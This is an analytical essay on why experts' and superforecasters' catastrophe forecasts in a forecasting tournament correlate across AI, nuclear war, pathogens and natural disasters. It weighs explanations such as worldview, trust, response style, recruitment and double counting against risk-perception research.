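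Williams suggests that people may not have connected their forecasts of leaks and attacks with their overall forecasts, or that experts may have been considering something the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. More simply, the groups may agree about how often outbreaks will start but disagree about how far they will spread. That would be a disagreement about resilience, although experts could also be imagining deadlier pathogens.

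FRI did not ask participants to explain their answers in the separate surveys on extinction from pathogens, so those surveys contain no arguments about whether islands or remote villages would survive an engineered plague.

### From catastrophe to extinction

The nearest thing to a numerical measure of resilience is the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's overall medians give a share of 30% for experts (6% divided by 20%) and 11% for superforecasters (1% divided by 9%). But a ratio of medians may not match what any individual believes. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 8%, 20% and 60%, and the chance of extinction at 6%, 1% and 9%, respectively. The medians are 20% and 6%, which give a ratio of 30%, but the forecasters' own shares are 75%, 5% and 15%.

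The overall share of catastrophes that would end in extinction also depends on which catastrophes a person expects. Two forecasters might agree that a quarter of AI catastrophes and 2% of all others would end in extinction. If one expects a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe and 8% for the rest, their overall share is about 16%. If the other expects 2% and 7%, theirs is about 7%. The first forecaster's share is more than twice the second's, though they agree about resilience. The gap between experts and superforecasters is somewhat larger, at a factor of 2.7.

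Looking at one danger at a time avoids this second problem. In the XPT, the median nuclear specialist put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, and the median superforecaster put it at 4%. Dividing their extinction forecasts by these figures gives shares of 6.9% and 1.9%. The specialists' forecast of catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', and their share was 3.7 times as high. Multiplying these two ratios gives the 7.4-fold gap on extinction. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of that gap concerns what would happen after a tenth of humanity had died.

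The same calculation is possible for the other dangers, using the medians already given. Each ratio is the experts' forecast divided by the superforecasters'.

| Danger | Ratio for catastrophe | Ratio for extinction | Part of the extinction gap that arises after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 | 7.9 | 16% |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 7.4 | 65% |
| Engineered pathogen | 4.7 | 100 | 66% |
| Natural pathogen | 1.5 | 5.6 | 76% |

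The figures for natural pathogens are uncertain. Clancy gives the experts' median for catastrophe as 1.5%, but Williams gives 0.85%, slightly below the superforecasters' 1%. If Williams is right, the whole gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts comes from disagreement about what happens after a catastrophe. Only seven biosecurity experts completed the final survey, so the result for engineered pathogens is uncertain too.

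A forecaster can expect a high share of catastrophes to end in extinction without doubting society's resilience, as with the virus designed to kill everyone. A nuclear specialist might likewise expect the worst wars to involve far larger arsenals than a superforecaster does. She would then expect a larger share of nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, even if she held ordinary views about how well harvests and hospitals would hold up.

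Still, disagreement about nuclear war and pathogens seems more closely tied to views about society's resilience than to views about regulation, at least when the question is extinction. The groups in the nuclear policy study nearly agreed about what six policies could achieve together, and the gap between their forecasts barely narrowed when they assumed those policies were in place. In the XPT, nuclear specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about whether humanity would survive a catastrophe than about whether one would happen. For AI, however, most of the disagreement is about whether the catastrophe happens at all. Distrust of regulators could contribute to that disagreement, but the XPT's forecasts take everything into account, so they can't show how much of it comes from distrust and how much from beliefs about the technology.

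## Do general attitudes explain how the public judges many risks?

Since the 1980s, researchers have surveyed the public about many dangers, from nuclear waste to crime, and separately asked the same people about their trust in officials and the kind of society they want. FRI didn't do this in the XPT. In the surveys, people who rated one hazard high tended to rate most others high, but trust and general attitudes explained little of that tendency.

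### Four views of nature

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky began this research with *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that people come to fear whatever threatens the way of life they favour, an idea called the cultural theory of risk. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that the theory sorts ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves. "Grid" is how far rank, sex, age or office determines what a person may do. An egalitarian who dislikes both rank and competition tends to see industry as a source of injustice, so she readily believes that a factory is poisoning a river. An individualist suspects that the same claim is an excuse to restrict business.

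Later cultural theorists linked each way of life to a view of nature. They often picture nature as a ball on a surface and ask what happens when someone pushes it.

| Way of life | View of nature | What happens to the ball | Likely response to a new danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Robust | It sits in a deep bowl and rolls back | Let people experiment |
| Egalitarian | Fragile | It sits on an upturned bowl and any push sends it off | Avoid the danger |
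| Hierarchical | Robust within limits | It sits in a shallow dip and only a hard push sends it over the edge | Let experts find the limit and enforce it |
| Fatalist | Unpredictable | It rolls about on a flat surface | Cope with whatever comes |

The robust and fragile views are close to high and low estimates of societal resilience. People who hold the hierarchical view also believe that regulation is effective, since they rely on experts and officials to keep people within the limits. The match is approximate, because someone can think that ecosystems are fragile and still expect hospitals and vaccine makers to cope well.

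Unlike the worldview hypothesis, Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory predicts that each group will notice some dangers and overlook others. Kahan gives the example of a rancher who values both independence and traditional authority. He is unconcerned about the methane from his cows but worries that sexual nonconformity will bring disorder. Among people like him and their opponents, concern about two dangers could be positively correlated, negatively correlated or unrelated, depending on whose way of life each danger discredits.

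The same people might worry about AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons because all three come from advanced technology and powerful organisations. This theory explains less well why the XPT participants most worried about AI also gave much higher forecasts of natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts, which nobody causes.

### How strong are the links?

Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, tested the theory with two surveys of residents of San Francisco and Oakland. He built scales for the hierarchical, egalitarian and individualist outlooks and correlated them with people's concerns about society, but published only the statistically significant correlations. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg repeated the study with 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California (*World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, 1998). They rated 36 social problems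 on a seven-point scale, from "no problem at all" to "a very extreme problem". They also rated 51 technological and environmental risks from 0 to 100, which Dake's respondents had not done.

Sjöberg's correlations were close to Dake's, although about 15 years separated the two sets of answers. Four of them show the selective pattern that cultural theory predicts.

| Concern | Correlation with egalitarianism | Correlation with individualism |
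|---|---|---|
| Racial injustice | 0.59 | −0.41 |
| Dangers associated with technology | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Nuclear war | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Foreign attack on the United States | −0.15 | 0.36 |

Egalitarians worried more about technology and nuclear war, and individualists worried more about foreign attack. But these correlations are too weak for worldview to link the worries closely. If egalitarianism were the only link between worries about technology and nuclear war, those worries would correlate at only 0.07 (0.36 × 0.20). The correlation between worries about nuclear war and foreign attack would be −0.03.

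Even the highest correlation in the table is partly an artefact. One of the eight statements Kahan lists from Dake's egalitarianism scale is that racial injustice is a very serious problem. Two others are that American interference abroad and the misuse of expert knowledge are very serious problems, and both of these are also on the list of concerns. To that extent, Dake and Sjöberg were correlating an answer with itself. Trying to explain catastrophe forecasts by asking forecasters how fragile the world is would run a similar risk, since a person may call the world fragile simply because they expect a catastrophe.

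Sjöberg objected mainly that the scales explained so little. He calculated how much of the variation between people each set of attitudes could account for, averaged over all the concerns and risks.

| Attitudes used to explain the ratings | Social concerns | Risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Dake's three cultural scales | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Four measures of political attitudes | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Trust in officials | 23.1% | 2.6% |
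| Trust, dissatisfaction with everyday life, and general sensitivity to risks and problems | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| The same, plus Dake's scales | 39.5% | 48.7% |

Under the one-factor model, the cultural scales could produce a correlation of at most about 0.03 between two risks. In a sample of this size, three scales unrelated to risk judgments would explain about 2% of the variance by chance, unless Sjöberg already corrected for that.

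Studies done mainly in Europe with a British version of the scales had explained only about 5% of the variation, so his result wasn't peculiar to Fresno. Some researchers blamed unreliable questions for the low figure, but Sjöberg calculated that perfectly reliable scales would have raised it only to 7%.

Part of the dispute was about how to describe a weak relationship. If a scale explains 5% of the variation in perceived risk, the correlation between them is about 0.22. A person one standard deviation above average on the scale would typically rate the risk about a fifth of a standard deviation above average, which is hardly noticeable. Comparing only people two standard deviations above average with people two below gives a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, which looks large on a bar chart. Sjöberg objected to such comparisons because one can always find an effect by choosing extreme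 enough groups. He also complained that two researchers had described egalitarianism as strongly related to concerns about technology when the correlations for its subscale were −0.22, −0.10, −0.01 and 0.02.

### Kahan's reply

Kahan agrees that Dake's scales were poor. They were unreliable, and one person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, in which case cultural theory doesn't clearly predict what that person will fear. Kahan and his collaborators replaced them with two scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. People say how far they agree with statements such as "The women's rights movement has gone too far" or "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives."

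The short versions have reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.76, measured by Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as answers to the items become more consistent. Dake's scales had scored between 0.60 and 0.73 in Fresno. The new scales are more reliable, but by Sjöberg's calculation better reliability alone can't turn a weak relationship into a strong one. They would also have to measure something that matters more to how people judge risks.

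Kahan argues that general attitudes do explain how the public judges many risks. In a survey of 1,800 Americans, white men were less worried than other people about climate change, air pollution and nuclear power. The racial difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for worldview, and the difference between the sexes disappeared once they accounted for the extreme scepticism of hierarchical white men. For these and several other risks, Kahan reports that worldview explained more of the variation than education, income, personality or political ideology. This is a lower standard than Sjöberg's, because worldview can explain more than the other factors and still explain fairly little.

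An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, gives stronger evidence. About 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing of it. Kahan and his collaborators gave some of about 1,850 people a balanced account of its risks and benefits, and the others no information. Without the account, about 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. With it, 86% of the hierarchical individualists thought so, and 23% of the egalitarian communitarians. These figures come from a statistical model that compares people of sharply opposed outlooks, so Sjöberg's warning about extreme groups applies. Still, the researchers assigned the information at random, and people who read the same account came to opposite conclusions.

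The experiment suggests how someone could form similar opinions of two dangers without knowing of any connection between them. A superforecaster reading about AI risk for the first time might interpret the arguments in line with a general attitude to new technology. But the groups in the XPT did not move further apart over months of argument, which they should have done if this had been the main process.

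### Does trust make a hazard seem safer?

Trust in officials is the nearest thing in these surveys to a belief about regulatory effectiveness. Sjöberg asked his respondents whether officials handled each of the 36 social problems well or badly, considering both their competence and their trustworthiness. He didn't publish the correlations between these answers, but one can work out the average from their reliability. For k items with reliability α, it is roughly

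α ÷ [k − (k − 1)α]

A reliability of 0.946 across 36 items implies an average correlation of about 0.33 between items. People who thought officials handled one problem badly tended to think they handled other problems badly too, though with many exceptions, so there seems to be a general belief about institutions.

Trust predicted people's concerns much better than it predicted their risk ratings. It explained 23.1% of the variation in concerns, but Sjöberg used two measures there: a person's average trust and their opinion of how officials handled that particular problem. Someone who thinks officials handle poverty disgracefully will naturally call poverty a serious problem. For the 51 risks he used only average trust, which explained 2.6% of the variation in ratings. That is a correlation of about 0.16, far below the roughly 0.7 that trust would need with each of two risks to account for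 a correlation of 0.5 between them.

This is probably the strongest evidence in the surveys against the worldview hypothesis, but the measure of trust was imprecise. It included trust in officials' handling of moral decline and strikes, which may have little to do with what people think of nuclear inspectors. A question about trust in the agencies responsible for preventing catastrophes might have been a better measure.

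The psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that trust was closely related to perceived risk for hazards that people knew little about, but not for those they knew well. It makes sense to rely on the authorities when you can't judge a danger yourself. By that reasoning, trust should matter a good deal for catastrophes, since nobody has experienced the death of a tenth of humanity. It should matter less for a specialist's forecasts in her own field than for her forecasts in other fields. One could check this with the XPT's individual answers.

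Even a strong correlation would not show that trust makes people feel safer. Someone who dislikes genetically modified food may conclude that it is dangerous and that the regulators who approved it can't be trusted. If a general dislike of the technology correlates at 0.6 with perceived risk and at −0.6 with trust, then trust and perceived risk will correlate at −0.36, though neither affects the other. In 2005 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon argued that trust in the regulation of genetically modified food was largely a consequence of general attitudes to the technology. A survey taken at one moment can't settle the question. It would help to survey the same people before and after a scandal that discredited a regulator but revealed nothing new about the technology, and see whether they came to think the technology more dangerous.

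Trust can also increase worry when the authorities are the ones giving the warning. During the covid-19 pandemic, people with less trust tended to think the disease was less severe. Something similar could happen with AI, since many of the most prominent warnings come from researchers and companies that work on it. A person who distrusts every institution might expect regulators to fail but also dismiss the warnings, and these two effects could roughly cancel out in their forecast.

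### People who rate one hazard high rate most hazards high

Sjöberg's best predictor of how someone would rate a risk was how they rated the others. For each of the 51 risks, he averaged the person's ratings of the other 50 and called the result risk sensitivity. He did the same for the concerns to get concern sensitivity. When he added these two averages to trust and dissatisfaction with everyday life as predictors, the share of variation in risk ratings that he could explain rose from 2.6% to 47.9%. Averaging 50 ratings removes most of what is peculiar to single hazards, so the correlation between any two ratings must have been near 0.5 or a little lower.

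That is a substantial cross-risk correlation, and the cultural scales added less than one percentage point to it. But sensitivity doesn't really explain the correlation, because saying that a person fears nuclear waste because they fear most things only restates it. Sjöberg left open whether it reflected true sensitivity to danger or a habit of using the upper part of the scale. Such a habit could also explain correlated probability forecasts. He tested one likely cause, a tendency to be dissatisfied with everything, by asking how satisfactory people found 25 ordinary features of life. The answers were only weakly related to the risk ratings, so general dissatisfaction doesn't seem to explain much of the correlation.

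Among the social concerns, the average correlation was much lower, at about 0.23 by the formula above. One reason may be that the list mixed worries of the left, such as racial injustice, with worries of the right, such as federal over-regulation, while the 51 risks were all technological or environmental. If so, cultural theory helps explain why some dangers are less correlated than others, though it can't explain why the correlations are mostly positive.

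Kahan's data show a similar pattern. Ratings of the risks of climate change, air pollution and nuclear power correlated at about 0.46 on average, judging from their reliability. People who said they already knew about nanotechnology also gave lower ratings to the risks of the internet, mad cow disease, nuclear power, genetically modified food and guns. Kahan attributes this to worldview, because hierarchical individualists were more likely to claim such knowledge. This explains the ratings for guns and nuclear power well, since the theory expects hierarchical individualists to dismiss those risks. It is less clear why their worldview would make them less worried about mad cow disease.

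### Belief in the end of the world

Billet, White and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying catastrophe forecasts in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed another 1,409 in the United States. Participants across the studies came from the United States and Canada. Nearly one in three people in the American survey expected the world to end within their lifetime. Such expectations need not be religious. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, traced the same impulses in revolutionary socialism and fascism.

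*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes the questionnaire's five dimensions: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much personal influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Billet and colleagues then randomly assigned each person to read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Examples included nuclear war, pandemics and unregulated AI. People rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme measures against it.

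People who thought the world would end soon, or that humans would cause its end, rated the risks as more severe. Those who expected God to end it were less willing to support extreme action. One XPT participant apparently combined a belief in divine control with a low forecast, but someone can hold that belief and still expect the end very soon.

End-of-world beliefs had larger effects than Dake's scales. They accounted for about 15% of the variation in perceived severity and 16% of the variation in tolerance of risk, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). If the same combination of beliefs explained 15% of the variation for every kind of risk, it would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between people's ratings of any two risks, such as AI and pandemics. Billet and colleagues could not observe that correlation directly, because each person rated only one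 kind of risk.

Whether the beliefs explain the ratings is also debatable. Someone who says that humans will soon bring about the end of the world has made something like a combined forecast of AI, nuclear and biological catastrophe, so it would be strange for them to consider nuclear war a minor risk. The relationship may therefore be another example of the correlation between risks rather than a reason for it. Petrova reports that the relationship persisted when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and conspiratorial thinking, which rules out some common causes but not this overlap between the beliefs and the ratings.

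People also had different events in mind. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the physical destruction of the planet. Some expect a utopia to follow. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk, but they also supported extreme measures more strongly, such as spending 10% of American GDP or imposing martial law. The researchers could not explain this. One possibility is that some people choose high answers whatever the question.

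The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* describes a project that could provide a better comparison. The project covers public views of supervolcanoes, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, AI and bioweapons, nearly the same list as the XPT's. If the same people judge all of these risks, researchers could see whether those who fear bioweapons also fear supervolcanoes, and whether trust in governments makes any difference to how much people fear supervolcanoes.

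### From the public to trained forecasters

People can be equally concerned about two risks while thinking one is much more likely. A person might rate climate change and nuclear war 80 out of 100 each because both are terrible and governments should do more about them, yet think the first nearly certain and the second very unlikely. Concern scales also cover a narrower range than probability forecasts. Sjöberg's risk scale ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, so the highest answer was only twenty times the lowest answer above zero, while XPT forecasts of extinction from AI differed by factors of many thousands. Two forecasters who both chose 5 on Sjöberg's scale could therefore give very different percentages.

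The public also had no incentive to answer carefully. Sjöberg's respondents each earned $10 for their church whatever they wrote, and never learned how well they had judged a risk. Superforecasters have seen their scores on many short-run questions, which should make them less likely to base a number on a general feeling of alarm. But on the XPT's long-run questions, they had no more feedback or direct reward for accuracy than Sjöberg's respondents. Superforecasters' education may not help much either, since Sjöberg notes that education is only weakly related to perceived risk.

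General attitudes could matter even more among forecasters than among the public, because attitudes explain more of the disagreement in groups whose attitudes vary widely. Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter surveyed leaders of American institutions, from the military to the liberal media, and used measures of liberalism and alienation to explain over 40% of the variation in how dangerous they thought nuclear power plants were. When Sjöberg gave versions of those measures and two others to members of one congregation in Fresno, he explained 4.9% of the variation in their concern about nuclear energy. He thought Rothman and Lichter's questions about risk might also have been closer to politics, which could explain some of the difference. But an XPT sample of superforecasters and people who study catastrophes for a living may be more like those leaders than like the congregation.

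## What else could make the forecasts move together?

A forecaster can give high probabilities of AI catastrophe, pandemics and nuclear war without any firm opinion about regulators or vaccine stockpiles. The cause could be how she tends to assign probabilities, the people she spends time with, a belief that AI will cause the other disasters, an anxious temperament, or a combination of these.

### Turning a hunch into a number

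Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, so their answers depend heavily on the form of the question. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger describes how FRI went back to the members of the public who had put extinction by 2100 at 5%, and extinction from AI at 2%. FRI showed them eight or ten rare events with known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked again, this time for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. Those figures are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the same people's earlier answers.

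FRI had changed both the format and the examples, so the survey can't show which lowered the forecasts. The format may matter. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using expected frequencies, such as 1 in 10,000, for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But it warns that people may mistake a larger denominator for a larger risk, and so think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Some of FRI's respondents could have entered a huge X in "1 in X" because they were very worried, which would have made their forecasts too low.

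The examples probably mattered too. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability left on it. Karger thinks they may have been badly calibrated, or may only have meant that the risk was very low. Examples can also push an estimate up. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

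A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether the experts' high forecasts for AI were also a product of the percentage format. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The commenter accepted this but replied that the effect could still be large. If the "1 in X" question lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, both groups would have been less affected than the public, but their forecasts would still be almost unrecognisable. As of September 2024, FRI had not tried the experiment on either group.

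Another participant in the discussion suspected that the examples, rather than the format, lowered the forecasts, and proposed a test. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with death by lightning at 0.0003%. The other would see common events in the "1 in X" form, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. The first group should give much lower forecasts of extinction if the examples are responsible, and the second group should if the format is.

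None of this explains the correlation yet, because a question that lowers everyone's forecasts by the same factor leaves the correlation on a logarithmic scale unchanged. Response style produces a correlation only if people differ in how they turn a hunch into a number, and they seem to. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. Another optimist might have said one in a million. If each of them used numbers the same way for nuclear war and pandemics as for AI, their forecasts would differ enormously on every danger, even if their underlying views were the same.

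In the public survey, AI made up 40% of the median extinction risk when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in the "1 in X" form. AI's share hardly changed, even though the medians for AI risk and total risk both fell by a factor of more than half a million. (These are ratios of medians, and individuals may have changed their comparisons more.) People seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how the dangers compared but only a very loose idea of how large the numbers should be.

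A loose scale can produce a very high correlation. Suppose that people's beliefs about different dangers are unrelated and typically vary by a factor of about three, which is a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose too that their habits with small numbers vary by a factor of ten, a standard deviation of 1. By the one-factor formula, the correlation between any two forecasts is

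1² ÷ (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

though nobody's view of one danger has anything to do with their view of another.

Researchers could test whether response style explains the correlation by asking forecasters about deaths from lightning, bee stings and falling fridges, whose frequency is roughly known. If a forecaster puts death by lightning at 1 in 3,000, she has overstated it a hundredfold, and researchers could divide her catastrophe forecasts by a hundred before calculating the correlation. If the correlation survived that correction, or if people's errors about lightning were unrelated to their catastrophe forecasts, response style would be a less plausible explanation. Karger mentions a large experiment on forecasting rare events, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, whose early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. It had only a few hundred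 participants when he described it.

### Who took part

A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) announcement quotes the XPT report as saying that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them give priority to preventing human extinction. Those percentages amount to a little over 40 of the 169 participants. FRI's recruitment methods would have made this more likely, because it asked people in its professional networks to forward the invitation to experts they knew, as well as contacting laboratories, companies and think tanks.

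As with experts and superforecasters, pooling people from two circles can create a correlation that neither circle has on its own. Here are eight invented forecasters, four from a circle that worries about catastrophes and four from outside it.

| Forecaster | From the worried circle? | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | No | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Julia | No | 0.1% | 1% |
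| Karim | No | 1% | 0.1% |
| Lena | No | 1% | 1% |
| Marta | Yes | 1% | 1% |
| Nils | Yes | 1% | 10% |
| Olga | Yes | 10% | 1% |
| Pedro | Yes | 10% | 10% |

Among the outsiders, AI and nuclear forecasts are uncorrelated. Karim and Lena, for example, agree about AI but differ tenfold about nuclear war. The correlation is also zero within the worried circle. Across all eight people, however, it is 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, because a 10% forecast for AI reveals which circle someone belongs to.

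The experts alone are such a mixture, since 42% of them had attended a meetup. If attendance explained the correlation, it should be stronger among the experts than among the superforecasters, very few of whom had attended. With a tenfold gap between attenders and others, and the same spread within each circle as in the table, the correlation would be about 0.49 among experts and 0.25 among superforecasters. It would be strong evidence against this explanation if the correlation were equally strong in both groups, or just as strong among people who had never been to a meetup. FRI has the forecasts and survey answers needed to check this.

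Some kinds of recruitment would lower the correlation between forecasts of different risks. Suppose half of all people fear AI, half fear nuclear weapons, and the two fears are unrelated. If everyone with at least one of these fears goes to work on catastrophic risk, a third of the specialists will fear both dangers, a third only AI and a third only nuclear weapons. The correlation between the two fears among these specialists is −0.5. Specialists who entered the field because one danger frightened them should therefore show less cross-risk correlation than the general public. Recruitment would produce a positive correlation if it drew on a circle whose members give high forecasts for everything, but those high forecasts would still need explaining.

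Forecasts could also move together because people in the same circle read the same books and borrow the same numbers. Anyone who takes all their forecasts from Ord's table in *The Precipice* will be well above the median superforecaster on AI and engineered pathogens. But copying Ord doesn't explain the nuclear specialists' median forecast of 0.55% for extinction from nuclear war, which is more than five times his figure. A commenter under FRI's announcement was surprised to see such a high number from specialists drawn from a pool with so many effective altruists.

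Attendance at a meetup is a crude measure of involvement in the movement, since someone who went once counts the same as someone who has organised her career around it. People may also have attended because they were already worried.

### Disasters that belong to two questions

A forecaster who expects AI to cause a pandemic or a nuclear war may count the same disaster as both an AI catastrophe and a biological or nuclear one. Karger points out in Rodriguez and Harris's interview that FRI wasn't trying to measure the risk from each source independently.

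The medians already given provide a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that engineered pathogens account for a quarter of the AI risk in each group's forecast and nuclear war for another quarter, and that people counted these disasters both as AI risk and as pathogen or nuclear risk. The table removes AI's part from the pathogen and nuclear forecasts. The specialists are biosecurity experts for pathogens and nuclear experts for war. For each disaster, AI's part is a quarter of the AI specialists' 12% forecast or of the superforecasters' 2.13%.

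| Catastrophe by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen, as forecast | 4% | 0.85% | 4.7 |
| Engineered pathogen, without AI's part | 1% | 0.32% | 3.1 |
| Nuclear war, as forecast | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Nuclear war, without AI's part | 5% | 3.5% | 1.4 |

On a logarithmic scale, the overlap would account for about a quarter of the disagreement over pathogens and nearly half of the disagreement over nuclear war. These are probably overestimates, because the biosecurity and nuclear specialists may have been much less worried about AI than the AI specialists were, which would leave less AI risk to count twice.

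Double counting should also make the forecasts for separate causes add up to more than the forecast for a catastrophe from any cause. The specialists' medians for AI, nuclear war and the two kinds of pathogen add up to about 25%, while the experts' median for any cause was 20%. Allowing for the chance of two separate disasters would lower the 25% only to about 23%. The superforecasters' four medians add up to 8%, less than their 9% for any cause. This hints at double counting among the experts but not the superforecasters, though the experts' sum would also be too high if specialists gave higher forecasts for their own field than other experts did. Adding up each person's own forecasts would be a better test.

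The other dangers can also affect the risk from AI. In FRI's later project on AI risk, a declared war between major powers was among the events that would most change the concerned group's AI forecasts, perhaps because it could speed up AI development, which is the reason Karger gives. Someone who gives war a high probability would then have a reason to give a high forecast for AI, even with no opinion about institutions in general.

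Overlap between the events is the easiest rival explanation to test by changing the questions. FRI could ask half of a new group of forecasters to leave out any epidemic or war in which AI played a decisive part, and the other half to count everything. If the correlation were equally strong in both halves, overlap would not be the cause.

### Openness and neuroticism

In another comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, someone suggested that two of the five broad traits psychologists often use to describe personality could explain the XPT's results. These are openness, which includes a willingness to entertain unusual ideas, and neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. The suggestion remains untested.

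The commenter reasoned that spending months on a forecasting tournament is a stranger decision for experts than for superforecasters, who already think of themselves as people who do such things. The experts who signed up would therefore be unusually open people, readier than their colleagues to accept arguments that humanity could go extinct this century. The commenter took the experts' high dropout rate as a sign that many of them had second thoughts. But experts are often busy, as Karger says in the interview, and that would explain the dropout rate just as well. One participant who stayed to the end said they did so because they had made a commitment, believed in the value of forecasting and wanted the money.

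Neuroticism here means a general expectation that the world is dangerous. The commenter thought this might explain why the people most and least worried about AI agreed so closely about short-run events. Anxiety would have little effect on estimates of what a training run will cost, but people asked about extinction by 2100 would fall back on their general sense of danger.

The two traits should produce different patterns. Openness should raise forecasts most for dangers that sound like science fiction, so it would affect forecasts about AI more than those about nuclear war, which has been a familiar fear since the 1940s. That makes openness a poor explanation for a correlation across all the dangers. Neuroticism should raise every forecast, and presumably also a person's estimate of her own chance of dying in a car accident. If anxious participants overestimated the danger of car accidents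 but gave ordinary forecasts of nuclear war, the neuroticism explanation would have failed.

The little evidence there is comes from the public and counts slightly against personality as an explanation. The link between end-of-world beliefs and perceived risk persisted after Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, and general dissatisfaction explained little in Sjöberg's survey. As with trust, a personality trait would have to be closely related to the forecasts to matter much.

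To test the idea, the commenter proposed giving all the participants a personality questionnaire and recruiting a third group, such as academics and doctoral students in unrelated subjects, for whom the tournament would be as large a demand on their time as it was for the experts. The commenter predicted that those who agreed to spend many hours debating global catastrophes with strangers would be high in openness and would also give high forecasts. If their forecasts were instead like the superforecasters', openness to odd projects would not explain why the experts' forecasts differed.

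### Asteroids, supervolcanoes and solar flares

A question about natural disasters can distinguish between some of these explanations, because AI is very unlikely to cause an asteroid impact. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the XPT excluded natural pathogens from its question about natural events that kill more than 10% of humanity, so people who distrust health services had no reason to include epidemics in their forecasts.

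Clancy reports forecasts of such a disaster by 2100 of 0.14% from the third of respondents most worried about AI and 0.01% from the least worried third. If the risk is constant, these forecasts imply one disaster about every 56,000 years and one about every 780,000 years, respectively. It is odd that people's opinions of AI predict how often they expect such a disaster, though neither rate is absurd on its face.

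Sjöberg's warning about extreme groups applies to this comparison too. If both sets of forecasts follow a bell curve on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the gap between the top and bottom thirds is about 2.2 × r × s, where r is the correlation and s is the standard deviation of the natural-disaster forecasts. A fourteenfold gap is 1.15 on that scale. If people's natural-disaster forecasts typically varied by a factor of ten (s = 1), the correlation with AI forecasts would be about 0.5. If they varied by a factor of a hundred (s = 2), it would be about 0.26. Neither correlation is negligible, but both are too small to suggest that one thing determines all of a person's forecasts.

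| Explanation | Does it predict the gap on natural disasters? |
|---|---|
| Response style | Yes, because the same habit affects every small number |
| Neuroticism | Yes, if an anxious person expects danger from everywhere |
| Openness | Weakly, since asteroids are a familiar danger |
| Recruitment from worried circles | Yes, if their members worry about nature too |
| Overlapping events | No |
| Beliefs about AI | No |
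| Distrust of regulators | Hardly at all |
| Doubts about society's resilience | Yes, but only part of it |

Response style does best on this test. The natural-disaster forecasts are so low that they could easily depend more on how people handle decimals than on what they know about volcanoes. Someone who regards 0.1% as practically zero will stop there, while someone else will give a much smaller number.

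Recruitment explains the pattern less well than the table suggests. If people who had attended an effective altruism meetup gave natural-disaster forecasts fourteen times as high as everyone else's, then, given how many in each group had attended, the experts' geometric mean should have been about 2.4 times the superforecasters'. But the two groups had almost the same median forecast for extinction from natural causes. We would not expect this if meetups explained the gap, although extinction and catastrophe are different questions, and groups with similar medians can have different geometric means.

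Forecasts may also move together because people who worry about catastrophes have read about all of them, including large eruptions that other people have never heard of. They would then give higher figures because they knew more, or because they had read only the alarming books. The cause would be a shared source of information rather than a worldview or a habit with numbers. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same geological and astronomical record before asking for forecasts. If the gap between worried people and others closed, differences in reading would explain it.

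The natural-disaster result shows that overlap and beliefs about AI can't fully explain the correlation, but they could explain part of it. They could still be the main reason AI forecasts correlate with pathogen forecasts in particular. The difference between that correlation and the one between AI and natural-disaster forecasts would roughly indicate how much explanations involving human institutions or AI could account for.

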